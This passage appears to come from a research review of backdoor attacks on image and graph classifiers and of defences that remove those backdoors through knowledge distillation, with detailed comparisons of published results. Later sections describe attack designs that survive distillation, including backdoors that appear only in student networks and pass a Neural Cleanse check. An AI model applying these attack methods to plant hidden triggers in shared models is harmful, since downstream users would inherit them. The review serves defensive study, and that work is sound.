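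The comparison may also have put attention distillation at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues say they ran it with its original settings, but they also describe it as ARGD with only the node loss. If the second description is accurate, its alignment term would have had a weight of about 1, whereas Li and colleagues used 10,000 or more in one experiment.

The results with less clean data better support aligning relations. With 1% of the training set, attention distillation left an ASR of 6.38% but reduced accuracy to 64.06%, while ARGD left an ASR of 3.58% and kept accuracy at 76.57%. With 20%, the two methods differed by only 1.27 points in ASR and 0.21 in accuracy. The extra constraints therefore help most when clean data is scarce, as Xia and colleagues expected, and in that case they improve accuracy more than they reduce ASR.

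A similar pattern appeared when weak teachers, trained from scratch on the clean images, replaced the fine-tuned teacher. Against CL, a teacher with 67.51% accuracy produced a student with 64.76% accuracy under attention distillation and 74.02% under ARGD. The ASRs were much closer, at 6.16% and 4.84% respectively.

To find out which loss was responsible, Xia and colleagues added them one at a time:

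| Losses added to fine-tuning | Average ASR (%) | Average ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 79.31 |
| Node | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| Node and edge | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| Node, edge and embedding | 2.41 | 80.38 |

The edge loss accounts for most of the gain over attention distillation. The embedding loss, by far the most complicated of the three, accounts for only 0.62 points. Xia and colleagues didn't test the edge or embedding loss without the node loss, so the table doesn't show whether aligning relations would be enough by itself.

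On a single BadNets image, the fine-tuned teacher had edges of 0.890 between the first and second groups and 0.873 between the second and third. The attention distillation student had edges of 0.984 and 0.734, and the ARGD student had 0.913 and 0.794. ARGD brought both edges closer to the teacher's than attention distillation did, even on an image with a trigger, but one image is weak evidence that this is why the ASR fell.

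### Exposing the backdoor during distillation

Ying and Wu (2024), in *NBA*, object that both earlier methods still transfer only one kind of knowledge. Because an attention map adds up the channels, two networks can have the same map while different channels do the work. Neural behaviour alignment (NBA) uses Gram matrices, which keep the information that the maps discard:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

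Here $k$ runs over the positions in the image, and the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is large when both respond strongly at the same positions. The student matches the teacher's Gram matrix at each layer, the change in that matrix from one layer to the next, and the teacher's output probabilities at a temperature of 5.

NBA's more important change is to the data. Since clean images rarely activate the backdoor, Ying and Wu alter each one slightly so that the student misclassifies it. They reason that a backdoor is a shortcut to the target label, so searching for small changes that fool the network is likely to find it. The student processes the altered image while the teacher processes the original, and training brings the student's internal response closer to the teacher's.

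This arrangement has an advantage when fine-tuning hasn't fully removed the teacher's backdoor, because the teacher receives only the clean image and so gives a normal response to copy. The weak point is the search, which doesn't target a particular label and may find an ordinary weakness of the network unrelated to the trigger. Ying and Wu report that NBA worked against six attacks and outperformed five other defences.

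### A network that teaches itself

Self-attention distillation uses no separate teacher. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divide the poisoned network into sections by depth and attach a small branch with its own classifier to the end of each shallow section. Using clean images, they train every classifier to predict the correct labels and each branch's attention map to match the map from the deepest part of the network. This aligns the layers with each other directly, whereas ARGD trains the network to copy the relations between layers from a teacher. The defender can remove all the branches after training.

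They tested it on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a larger network that had been hard to repair in earlier evaluations. With 5% clean data, the method reduced the average ASR over five attacks from 97.03% to 4.49%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. Attention distillation left an average ASR of 49.49%. Adversarial neuron pruning, the best of the other methods, left 18.42% and lowered accuracy by ten points. On Li and colleagues' smaller network, self-attention distillation reduced the Trojan attack's ASR to 4.87%, compared with 19.63% for attention distillation.

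The defences differed most clearly against ATTEQ-NN, an attack that chooses the trigger's position to suit the dataset and can place it over the main subject of the picture. On CIFAR-10, self-attention distillation reduced the ASR to 8.41%, while the other four defences left it at 88% or more. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the other four left the ASR at 100%. Self-attention distillation reduced it to 0.98% but also lowered accuracy from 70.85% to 61.23%.

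These results are strong, but it isn't obvious why the method works. The deepest part of a poisoned network seems a poor choice of teacher, since Gu and colleagues found neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only for the trigger. Another defence, SAGE, works in the opposite direction. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using benign shallow layers to guide the harmful deep ones.

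Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that distillation between parts of a network that are poisoned to different degrees makes all of them cleaner, and they cite attention distillation as proof. Li and colleagues' own experiments are evidence against this, because the attack success rate hardly fell when the poisoned network was the teacher and its fine-tuned copy was the student.

A simpler explanation is that the branch classifiers, which force the early layers to recognise clean objects directly, may change those layers enough to disrupt the signals the backdoor depends on. The published ablation removes the branches and the attention loss together, so it can't separate their effects.

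A second stage uses the poisoned training set, which most defenders in this literature don't have. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues discard its labels and use the repaired network to assign new ones where it is confident. The average ASR then fell to 1.89% and accuracy rose to 95.20%, above that of the original poisoned network. Without the first stage, relabelling left the ASR of the Blend attack at 99.93%, because a network with a working backdoor assigns the attacker's label to the triggered images again.

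### Networks that process graphs

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. At each layer, it updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. The trigger is usually a small group of nodes that the attacker attaches to or inserts into the graph. An attention map must give each node its own value, because a graph has no image grid on which to show where a layer responds.

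Zhang, Sun and colleagues give each node the sum of its squared activations, multiplied by its share of connections:

$$A_v = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\sum_{c}|F_{c,v}|^2$$

Here $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such number in the graph. If the best-connected node has ten neighbours, a node with two neighbours has a fifth of its weight. This weighting reflects how information spreads through the network, but a trigger on poorly connected nodes therefore adds little to the loss.

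GraphNAD keeps the fine-tuned teacher and matches attention maps layer by layer. It also matches relations between layers, but computes them from the full activations rather than from the maps. These relations therefore contain information that the maps lack, unlike ARGD's edges. GraphNAD compares them using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another.

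GraphNAD was designed to need less clean data. On a protein dataset, distilling the raw activations of one common type of network left an ASR of 59.21% with 20% clean data. With 3% clean data, GraphNAD left an ASR below 5% in all twelve combinations of four datasets and three attacks. Some of the tests were small, however. Its ASR of 1.47% on the protein data would result from one success in 68 attempts.

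Zhang and colleagues also tested GraphNAD against an attacker who knows the defence, a test that Li and colleagues had left to future work. This attacker trains the trigger so that the poisoned network's attention resembles a clean network's. GraphNAD still brought the ASR below 8% on all four datasets. Accuracy fell from 75.79% to 65.79% on the protein data and from 78.24% to 66.00% on a dataset of scientific collaborations, though Zhang and colleagues call the loss minimal.

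*GDetox* changes how the teacher is trained. It repairs encoders, networks that learn to represent graphs without labels and that other people then build classifiers on. Sui, Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning such an encoder on labelled data can strengthen the backdoor by pulling the trigger's features closer to the target class, so their teacher is a copy of the poisoned encoder that trains without labels. It learns to give a node similar representations in several altered versions of the same graph, including one altered to make this as hard as possible. The student then matches the teacher's attention maps, defined as in GraphNAD, and its final representations.

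Across five attacks and four node-classification datasets, this left an ASR between 0.27% and 3.65% and kept accuracy within two points of the original. When Sui and colleagues distilled logits instead, the ASR was 35 to 46 points higher. Using a fine-tuned teacher raised the ASR by 9 to 17 points.

Yet in one test the new teacher still had an ASR of 59.74%, while its student had an ASR of 0.37%. Li and colleagues' CL experiment also produced a student far cleaner than its teacher. The quality of the teacher still mattered. Three other ways of altering the graphs gave teachers with ASRs between 65.80% and 70.12% and students with ASRs between 8.32% and 25.42%, and the teachers with higher ASRs had students with higher ASRs.

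Longer training also lowered the student's ASR slightly, from 0.37% after 300 epochs to 0.26% after 500. GDetox doesn't seem to have the overfitting problem that led Li and colleagues to advise stopping early.

*MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several teachers at once to remove backdoors in federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor in the averaged model. *BadCleaner* had already applied attention-based distillation from several teachers to this problem, and *MultiKD* adapts the idea to graphs. In each round, the averaged model is the student and every model the participants uploaded is a teacher, including any poisoned ones. The server needs a small clean dataset of its own but doesn't try to identify the attackers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues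 reason that even a poisoned model can be a useful teacher because it behaves normally on clean graphs.

After repair, the attack success rate was at most 8.60% across four datasets and four attacks, some of which had succeeded more than 80% of the time before it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used ten participants, with five taking part in each round, but they don't state how many were malicious. That number matters a great deal because the student learns from the average over all its teachers.

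The papers on the two graph methods, GraphNAD and MultiKD, test each loss separately, which the ARGD ablation does not. In GraphNAD, attention maps alone left an ASR of 3.61% and relations alone left 10.31%, compared with 0.62% for both together. In MultiKD the order was reversed. On the protein data, maps alone left 42.62%, relations alone 14.12%, and both together 0.54%. In every case, the combination did better than either loss alone.

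MultiKD still relies on a server that everyone trusts. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues) removes that requirement by having each honest participant repair the model it downloads, using its own earlier knowledge as the clean reference.

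## The case for distilling a poisoned teacher into a re-initialised student

Most defences that align attention maps need a teacher that is at least partly clean. Distilling outputs into a re-initialised student can work with a fully poisoned teacher, because the teacher's outputs on clean images are still normal.

### The argument from the distillation data

Let $D$ be the distribution of images that the defender uses, $p_T(x)$ the teacher's probabilities for image $x$, and $p_S(x)$ the student's. Training minimises

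$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is an average over only the images that $D$ can produce, which are called the support of the distillation data. If none of these images contains the trigger, the loss doesn't include the teacher's response to the trigger.

If a second teacher had no backdoor but gave exactly the same probabilities as the poisoned one on every clean image, the loss and its gradients would be the same for both teachers. Two students that started from the same weights and trained on the same clean images in the same order would therefore end up identical, even though only one had a poisoned teacher. That student might still misclassify some triggered images, but no more often than if its teacher had been clean.

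Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, tested this on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They poisoned teachers with BadNets, Blend, Refool and WaNet, and distilled them into smaller students on clean images. The teachers' ASRs were between 96% and 100%, and no student's exceeded 1%. With BadNets, the ASR was 99.11% in the larger teacher and 0.11% in its student, about what random guessing would give. The students of poisoned teachers were also about as accurate as the student of a clean teacher.

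This is good evidence that ordinary triggers don't spread through clean images, but few defenders have so much data. The students also trained on correct labels, which accounted for 30% of the loss. The same architecture reached 69.76% accuracy without a teacher, compared with 70% to 71% for the distilled students, so a defender with that dataset could train a new network instead.

The argument also depends on three assumptions. One is that no clean image resembles the trigger. This is a safe assumption for a checkerboard in the corner, but less so for a slight warp or faint stripes, because real photographs contain distortions and regular textures. Even rare lookalikes could matter, since Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 50 images out of about 600,000. Attackers can also violate the assumption on purpose, as Lee and colleagues do with a backdoor tied to patterns already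 common in clean images.

The argument also assumes that the teacher's outputs on clean images carry no trace of the backdoor. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without training on any, presumably because the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits contained information about 3s. A poisoned teacher could reveal something about its target class in the same way.

Lee and colleagues identified the channels behind the backdoor by picking the four or eight that did most to produce the target label on triggered images. They then ranked these channels against ordinary ones by how much they contributed on 20,000 clean images. For the four conventional attacks, the backdoor channels fell between the 1st and 22nd percentiles, so their contribution to the clean outputs was small but not always zero.

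The last assumption is that the student's starting weights don't contain the backdoor. The loss can't remove behaviour it doesn't measure. If the student began as an exact copy of the teacher, the loss would already be zero and training would leave the backdoor in place. A student with entirely random weights avoids this problem, but it has to learn the whole task from the defender's images, and a few thousand may not be enough.

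### An early version, and a way to find poisoned images

Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, proposed distilling a poisoned network on clean, unlabelled images. They reasoned that clean data doesn't activate the backdoor. Their distilled network performed as well as one that had never had a backdoor.

*Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the student to find poisoned images in the original training set. If an attacker stamped a checkerboard on a photo of a frog and labelled it "aeroplane", the poisoned teacher would classify it as an aeroplane, but a clean student should classify it as a frog. Images on which the two disagree are treated as suspect.

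Flagging images on which the two networks disagree requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished network rarely has. It also produces false alarms when the networks disagree about clean images. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned images, if the networks disagreed on 2% of the other 45,000, this method would flag 900 clean images. Clean-label attacks would be harder to detect, because both networks may give the same answer for a triggered aeroplane labelled "aeroplane".

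*BeDKD* (2025) makes a similar comparison to find poisoned data. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned network on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, which disrupts the copy's ordinary knowledge, and then compares its outputs with the original's.

### Re-drawing part of the network

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, wanted the student to forget the backdoor without forgetting the whole task. They start with a copy of the poisoned network and replace a random selection of its weights with new random values. The share they replace, $\delta_l$, depends on the layer $l$. Each weight $i$ in that layer of the student starts as

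$$w_i^S = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } m_i = 1,\\ w_i^T & \text{if } m_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i^T$ is the teacher's weight, $r_i$ is a freshly drawn value, and the mask entry $m_i$ is 1 with probability $\delta_l$ and 0 otherwise. For example, if four teacher weights are (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 1.2), the new values are (0.1, 0.05, −0.2, −0.1) and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0), the student starts with (0.8, 0.05, 0.5, 1.2).

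The full procedure is short:

1. For each weight, draw a random number between 0 and 1. Replace the weight if the number is below $\delta_l$, and otherwise copy it from the teacher.
2. Give a batch of unlabelled clean images to both networks and compute their probabilities at temperature $T$.
3. Change the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, leaving the teacher as it is.
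4. Repeat the second and third steps for 100 epochs, then discard the teacher.

Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, whose main layers form eight blocks. They re-initialised 1% of the weights in the first convolutional layer and blocks 1 and 2, 3% in blocks 3 and 4, 9% in blocks 5 and 6, 27% in blocks 7 and 8, and 10% in the final classification layer. The ratios rise across the blocks because re-initialising early layers did more damage to the network's ordinary abilities.

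Overall, they replaced only about a fifth of the weights. Most of the new values were in the last two blocks, because those hold about three quarters of ResNet-18's weights. About six of the 576 weights in a first-block filter would be new, compared with about 1,240 of the 4,608 weights in most last-block filters. The procedure therefore changes nearly every filter in these blocks, but it changes the deep ones much more.

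The formal argument doesn't fully apply to this student because about 80% of its weights still come from the poisoned network, and some of these may support the backdoor. The method works only if re-initialising the rest breaks the connection between the trigger and the target label. Distillation can then restore performance on the ordinary task, and nothing in the clean images should rebuild the connection. Attention distillation may benefit from a similar disruption early in training, but in this method the defender causes it deliberately.

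Pang and colleagues' plots of the features just before the final layer fit this account. In a teacher poisoned with BadNets, clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and triggered images formed separate clusters far from them. As the student trained, the triggered images moved into the clusters of their true classes.

### Results with 2,500 unlabelled images

For each attack on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues trained 14 poisoned teacher networks. Five had the same target label but different random seeds, and the other nine each had a different target. The defender had 2,500 images from a part of the test set reserved for defence, so the teachers had not trained on them. The competing methods received the correct labels for these images, but the student was distilled without using the labels. The IAB attack generates a different trigger for each image. All figures are percentages.

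| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation | Neuron pruning | Distillation into re-drawn student | ACC before | ACC after distillation into re-drawn student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 9.70 | 4.67 | 2.56 | 3.00 | 92.76 | 92.15 |
| Blend | 100 | 5.20 | 5.06 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 94.48 | 93.16 |
| IAB | 91.35 | 9.46 | 2.17 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 87.46 | 86.42 |
| CL | 99.55 | 97.14 | 52.74 | 4.62 | 1.81 | 94.51 | 93.17 |
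| SIG | 95.09 | 5.41 | 1.88 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 93.71 | 92.58 |
| WaNet | 97.15 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 9.86 | 93.53 | 92.05 |
| Average | 97.18 | 21.31 | 11.26 | 1.56 | 3.74 | 92.74 | 91.59 |

Distillation cut the average attack success rate from 97.18% to 3.74% and lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. Adversarial neuron pruning achieved a lower attack success rate but reduced accuracy by 2.61 points.

The advantage over attention distillation comes entirely from the CL attack. Across the other five attacks, attention distillation left an average ASR of about 3.0%, compared with 4.1% for distillation into a re-initialised student. The CL result still matters because it shows what can happen when fine-tuning fails. Fine-tuning left that backdoor almost intact, and attention distillation, which relies on a fine-tuned teacher, removed only about half of it. Pang and colleagues' method doesn't depend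 on fine-tuning.

The WaNet result fits the argument less well. WaNet's ASR rose from 9.86% to 16.67% when distillation used 5,000 unlabelled images instead of 2,500. If clean images carry no information about the backdoor, adding more shouldn't strengthen it. Some ordinary photographs may look enough like slightly warped ones to weakly activate the teacher's backdoor. The teacher's full probabilities may also carry information about the backdoor, since the ASR was lower when the student copied only the teacher's top label.

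On GTSRB, distillation reduced the average attack success rate from 97.48% to 0.54%, while accuracy fell from 97.91% to 97.05%. The average attack success rate was 54.87% after fine-tuning, 31.83% after attention distillation, and 5.27% after the best method that used labels.

The largest gap was on SIG, whose stripes Pang and colleagues had made three times as strong as on CIFAR-10. Attention distillation left an ASR of 96.64%, while distillation into a re-initialised student left 1.59%. The fine-tuned and attention-distilled networks did become more accurate, reaching about 99.8%, because training on correct labels fixed some of the poisoned network's mistakes, whereas a student that copies that network's outputs also learns its mistakes.

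The advantage disappeared in a smaller test on ten ImageNet classes with four attacks. Distillation left an average ASR of 2.4%, against 1.7% for fine-tuning and 1.6% for attention distillation. But the distilled student was slightly more accurate than the models from either of the other methods, and distillation needed no labels. Pang and colleagues also distilled on images unrelated to the original task, with more mixed results.

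### When more of the training set is poisoned

When Pang and colleagues raised the share of CIFAR-10 training images poisoned with BadNets from 10% to 20%, the student's ASR rose from 3.0% to 19.3%. Every other defence they tested except fine-pruning left a lower ASR at the 20% rate. Attention distillation, for example, left 1.6%.

They suspect that the student inherits a bias towards the target class. With 20% of the images poisoned at random, about 28% of the training labels would be the target class, compared with 10% in a clean set. This imbalance may make the teacher favour that class when it is unsure, even on clean images, and the student would learn to do the same.

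Another test supports this explanation. Against an all-target attack, in which poisoning doesn't favour any one class, the ASR rose only from 7.2% to 9.9% when the poisoning rate doubled.

But a general bias can't account for the whole 19.3%. The student classified 88.6% of clean images correctly, an error rate of 11.4%. If it had assigned 19.3% of clean images from other classes to the target, its error rate would have been at least 17%. Triggered images therefore received the target label more often than clean ones. The trigger may simply make images harder to recognise, so that the bias affects more predictions. Some of the original backdoor may also have survived in the weights that the student kept. Repeating the test with students initialised entirely at random would help separate these explanations, because they would keep none of the teacher's weights.

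There is less independent evidence on this method than on attention distillation. Dunnett and colleagues call this use of distillation "knowledge filtering", but left Pang and colleagues' method out of their benchmark of 16 defences. They reasoned that it assumes access to images from outside the original task, and that a fair evaluation would need several such datasets, which would take too much computing power. However, the method doesn't require such images, and its best-known results use ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

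### Distilling poisoned encoders

Many developers download an image encoder, which turns each picture into an embedding, and train a small classifier on top. Like the graph encoders that GDetox repairs, image encoders often learn without labels (self-supervised learning). Every classifier built on a backdoored encoder may inherit the backdoor.

A self-supervised encoder has no class probabilities to distil. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) instead used CompRess, a method that compares each image with a random set of other images, called anchors. The teacher's similarity scores between the image and the anchors are turned into a probability distribution, which the student learns to reproduce. If the teacher places a photograph of a lorry close to two anchors and far from the rest, the student learns to do the same.

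Saha and colleagues justify the defence with the same argument, that the student never sees the trigger in the distillation data. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a test of CompRess against a newer attack, using 25%, 10% and 5% of the clean data. Distillation brought the attack success rate below 1% but significantly reduced accuracy.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* They poisoned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and used each to build classifiers for traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (STL10). They used two attacks. BadEncoder trains the encoder to give images containing the trigger embeddings close to those of the target class, while BASSL only adds poisoned images to the encoder's training data. The defender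 has 5% of the clean training images.

Han and colleagues varied the method of repairing the teacher, the student's starting weights and the distillation loss, of which they compared six. They repaired the teacher by fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning or MOTH, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. The student began as the poisoned encoder, a network with random weights, or a random network first trained on the clean images, a step they call a warm-up.

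With a fine-tuned teacher and a loss that matches attention maps, the averages over the three tasks were as follows, in percentages:

| Encoder | BadEncoder ASR | BadEncoder ACC | BASSL ASR | BASSL ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.17 | 75.92 | 62.01 | 72.83 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 21.60 | 68.03 | 13.91 | 69.81 |
| Student that began as the poisoned encoder | 27.50 | 69.54 | 9.32 | 70.68 |
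| Student that began with random weights | 17.48 | 70.22 | 5.89 | 69.50 |
| Student that began with a warm-up | 15.27 | 68.81 | 8.87 | 70.20 |

The study's most often quoted result is a fall in attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%, but the first figure is an average over both attacks, while the second matches the average for BadEncoder alone. Averaged over both attacks, the success rate after this version of the defence was about 18%.

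The BadEncoder results support the assumption about starting weights. All three students had the same teacher. The student that started as the poisoned encoder ended with a higher ASR than the teacher, while the other two ended with a lower ASR. The difference was clearest on house numbers, where the ASR was 51.71% for the poisoned start, 34.95% for the random start and 28.53% after a warm-up.

Even so, 34.95% is high for a student whose starting weights had never contained a backdoor. The fine-tuned teacher had an ASR of 37.06% on the same task, so the student may have learned some of the backdoor from the teacher's responses to clean images. Part of the figure also comes from images that already belong to the target class, which Han and colleagues include when they measure ASR. On STL10, which has ten equally common classes, even a clean, accurate classifier would therefore score about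 10%. The random students' ASRs on that dataset were close to this, at 11.88% for BadEncoder and 10.70% for BASSL. Without results for a clean encoder, it is hard to know how much of the remaining ASR reflects the backdoor.

Han and colleagues recommend a fine-tuned teacher, mainly because fine-tuning gave the best balance of accuracy and ASR in the teachers themselves. The students' results are less decisive. With a warm-up, students of fine-pruned teachers had slightly lower ASRs (15.01% for BadEncoder and 5.88% for BASSL) than students of fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage when students began with random weights. Against BadEncoder, these students averaged 70.22% accuracy with a fine-tuned teacher and 57.02% with a fine-pruned one.

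Whether a warm-up helps also depends on the teacher. Averaged over all four kinds of teacher, it gave the best balance of accuracy and ASR, but with a fine-tuned teacher it did no better overall than random weights. Small differences are weak evidence in any case, because three pairs of accuracy and ASR figures appear twice, identical to two decimal places, for different combinations of teacher and student, which suggests copying errors.

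The comparison also lacks a test with the unrepaired encoder as the teacher, which would bear directly on the argument from the distillation data. Han and colleagues mention this option but tested only repaired teachers. Their results show that fine-tuning was a good choice among four repairs, but not that a new student needs a repaired teacher. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the students ended with low ASRs even though the teacher had its full backdoor, but the models were classifiers rather than encoders.

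The choice of loss made less difference among the top-ranked results. With fine-tuned teachers and warm-up students, matching Zagoruyko and Komodakis's attention maps left an average ASR of 12.07% and lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, compared with 13.93% and 4.92 points for matching the raw features. A different attention loss cut the BASSL attack's ASR on traffic signs to 0.20%, but accuracy fell to 12.88%, leaving the classifier of little use.

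On STL10, larger triggers were harder to remove. A 15×15 trigger, which covers more than a fifth of a 32×32 image, still had an ASR of 36.27% after distillation, while triggers up to 10×10 were much easier to remove. On traffic signs, trigger size made little difference.

Han and colleagues also tested distillation against three newer attacks. It lowered the attack success rate of CTRL from 44.05% to 9.68% and that of DRUPE from 76.68% to 11.37%, but that of BLTO only from 52.45% to 40.95%. BLTO optimises the trigger and the encoder's representations together. Han and colleagues attribute its resistance to the backdoor's features being mixed with those of ordinary images, which makes it hard for a student to learn one without the other.

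## The case that distillation passes backdoors on

Researchers who hold this view accept that ordinary backdoors rarely survive distillation on clean images, and their own experiments confirm it. In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) distilled teachers they had poisoned with WaNet and three other attacks, two of them clean-label. The ASR was between 78.6% and 99.1% in the teachers but never exceeded 3.5% in the students, even when the student had a different architecture or trained on a different dataset.

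The case that distillation passes backdoors on concerns attackers who expect the victim to distil the network and plan for it. The argument that clean distillation data keeps the backdoor out of the student assumes that no clean image resembles the trigger and that the teacher's outputs on clean images carry no trace of the backdoor. Researchers have built attacks that violate each assumption, and one that works even when the teacher is clean.

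### Training the backdoor against a simulated student

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a backdoor to survive distillation. An attacker can't know which student the victim will train, so the researchers used a "shadow" network that imitated the teacher as a stand-in. They optimised both the trigger and the teacher. The attack's average success rate in the students was 95.92% on handwritten digits, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on GTSRB.

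These figures need to be compared with the trigger's effect on a student whose teacher was clean, because optimising a trigger can easily produce a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that makes ordinary networks misclassify almost any image.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) rebuilt the attack and compared students of clean and backdoored teachers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.41% on a network with no backdoor. The ASR was between 95.33% and 96.40% on three students trained to match that clean network's outputs, and between 91.62% and 95.63% on the corresponding students of a backdoored teacher. The teacher's backdoor therefore did not make the trigger more effective on the students.

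On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger alone had almost no effect, so the attack had to plant a backdoor for the trigger to work. But the attack also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 74.09% to 27.34%, and few people would choose a teacher that inaccurate. Ge and colleagues' original code isn't public, so their version may behave differently.

Wang and Zhao then tried to plant a backdoor whose trigger would barely affect a clean network. They gently fine-tuned an accurate, clean teacher to respond to a very faint trigger, without simulating a student. On CIFAR-10, the trigger had an ASR below 5% without the backdoor. Its ASR was 99.97% in the backdoored teacher and between 93.07% and 99.21% in students trained on that teacher's outputs. The teacher's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

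Even a backdoor triggered by a plain white square survived distillation. Its ASR was 98.50% in the teacher and 75.26% in a student trained to match the teacher's outputs. This is surprising because Lee and colleagues' BadNets backdoor also used a fixed patch, but it almost completely disappeared from the student.

The difference seems to come from how the attacker plants the backdoor. When Wang and Zhao fine-tuned the teacher with large training steps, its ASR was 100% but the student's was 3.64%. With much smaller steps, the student's ASR was 97.43%. They suggest that large steps let a network learn the trigger as a separate rule, while small ones make it adjust the features it uses for clean images. Those adjustments slightly change the teacher's outputs on clean images, and the student copies the changes.

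Their other results fit this explanation. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 3 increased the student's ASR from 21.09% to 96.00%. Higher temperatures give more weight to unlikely classes, where a slight bias towards the target would show up. The student's ASR also rose from 18.51% to 99.49% when imitation's share of the loss increased from a tenth to nine tenths. This evidence is indirect, however, because neither result measures the bias itself.

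### Backdoors that appear only in the student

A platform that checks the teacher might find the backdoors described so far. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) created teachers that classify triggered images correctly but whose students misclassify them. Their method, SCAR, repeatedly distils the teacher into a simulated student. It then adjusts the teacher so that the teacher classifies triggered images correctly while the simulated student gives the attacker's chosen answer.

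On CIFAR-10, the teacher's ASR was 1.50%, while the students' ranged from 77.28% to 99.94% across three student architectures and three kinds of distillation. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the teacher's ASR was 2.12% and the students' ranged from 52.98% to 91.96%, but the attack reduced the teacher's accuracy from 70.08% to 64.28%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 teachers with Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change that makes a model assign images of every kind to one class. It found nothing suspicious in two of the three teacher architectures. In the third it flagged two classes, but neither was the attacker's target. They conclude that developers should always test the student, even if the teacher has passed a security check.

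SCAR also depends on an optimised trigger. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a white patch, no student's ASR exceeded 2.09%. Wang and Zhao suspect that SCAR's trigger already fools most networks, and that the teacher has learned to resist it while the student hasn't. They tested a simpler version of SCAR without the simulated student. Its ASR in the students passed 50% only when the trigger raised a clean network's probability for the target class by about 88 percentage points or more.

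This criticism is probably only partly right. Wang and Zhao used only MobileNet-V2 as the student in that test, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the simulated student mattered less for MobileNet-V2 than for the other architectures. With distillation on outputs, removing the simulated student reduced ASR from 99.94% to 82.92% for MobileNet-V2, but from 86.31% to 31.42% for EfficientViT. Simulating distillation therefore seems to help the attack work across different architectures.

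The missing comparison is the trigger's effect on students of clean teachers. Chen and colleagues list an attack success rate of exactly zero for all 18 of these students. Ordinary classifiers assign at least a few triggered inputs to the attacker's target class by chance, so Chen and colleagues may have entered the zeros without applying the trigger.

A dormant backdoor of this kind is dangerous even if its trigger would also fool clean networks, because it evades the security check. But the danger may come from a weakness that most student networks already have rather than from anything the teacher passes on.

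### Triggers that clean images already contain

An attacker can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a trigger that many ordinary images already contain. Some of the defender's clean images then contain the trigger, and the teacher gives them the attacker's target label.

Liu and colleagues used the variance of an image's brightness, which measures its contrast. If $g_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$, $\bar g$ the average brightness and $n$ the number of pixels, the variance is

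$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2.$$

For example, four pixels with brightnesses of 100, 110, 120 and 130 have a variance of about 167. Stretching them to 85, 105, 125 and 145 leaves the average unchanged but raises the variance to about 667. In the main version of the attack, the trigger is a variance above some threshold, and the attacker changes the labels of training images that already exceed it. The attacker later activates the backdoor by increasing an image's contrast.

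The attacker relabelled 1% of the teacher's training images and did not control its training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% in the teacher and between 99.0% and 99.8% in the students. One student had a different architecture, and another trained on CINIC-10, a larger collection that includes images from ImageNet. A clean-label version of the attack also passed to the students, with ASRs between 94.3% and 98.8%.

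Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that variance has a similar distribution across datasets. They assume that an image's pixels are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is unrealistic because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Under this assumption, the variance of a 32×32 image would typically differ from the average by only about 4%, far less than in real photographs. The experiments are better evidence, since they show that CINIC-10 contains enough high-contrast images to pass the backdoor on.

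Lee and colleagues generalised the idea in a method called Discover-and-Relabel, or DAR. Instead of starting with a trigger and adding it to images, they search clean images for a pattern that already recurs and relabel the images that have it. The resulting rule is

$$R(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad d(\phi(x),p)<t_\rho,$$

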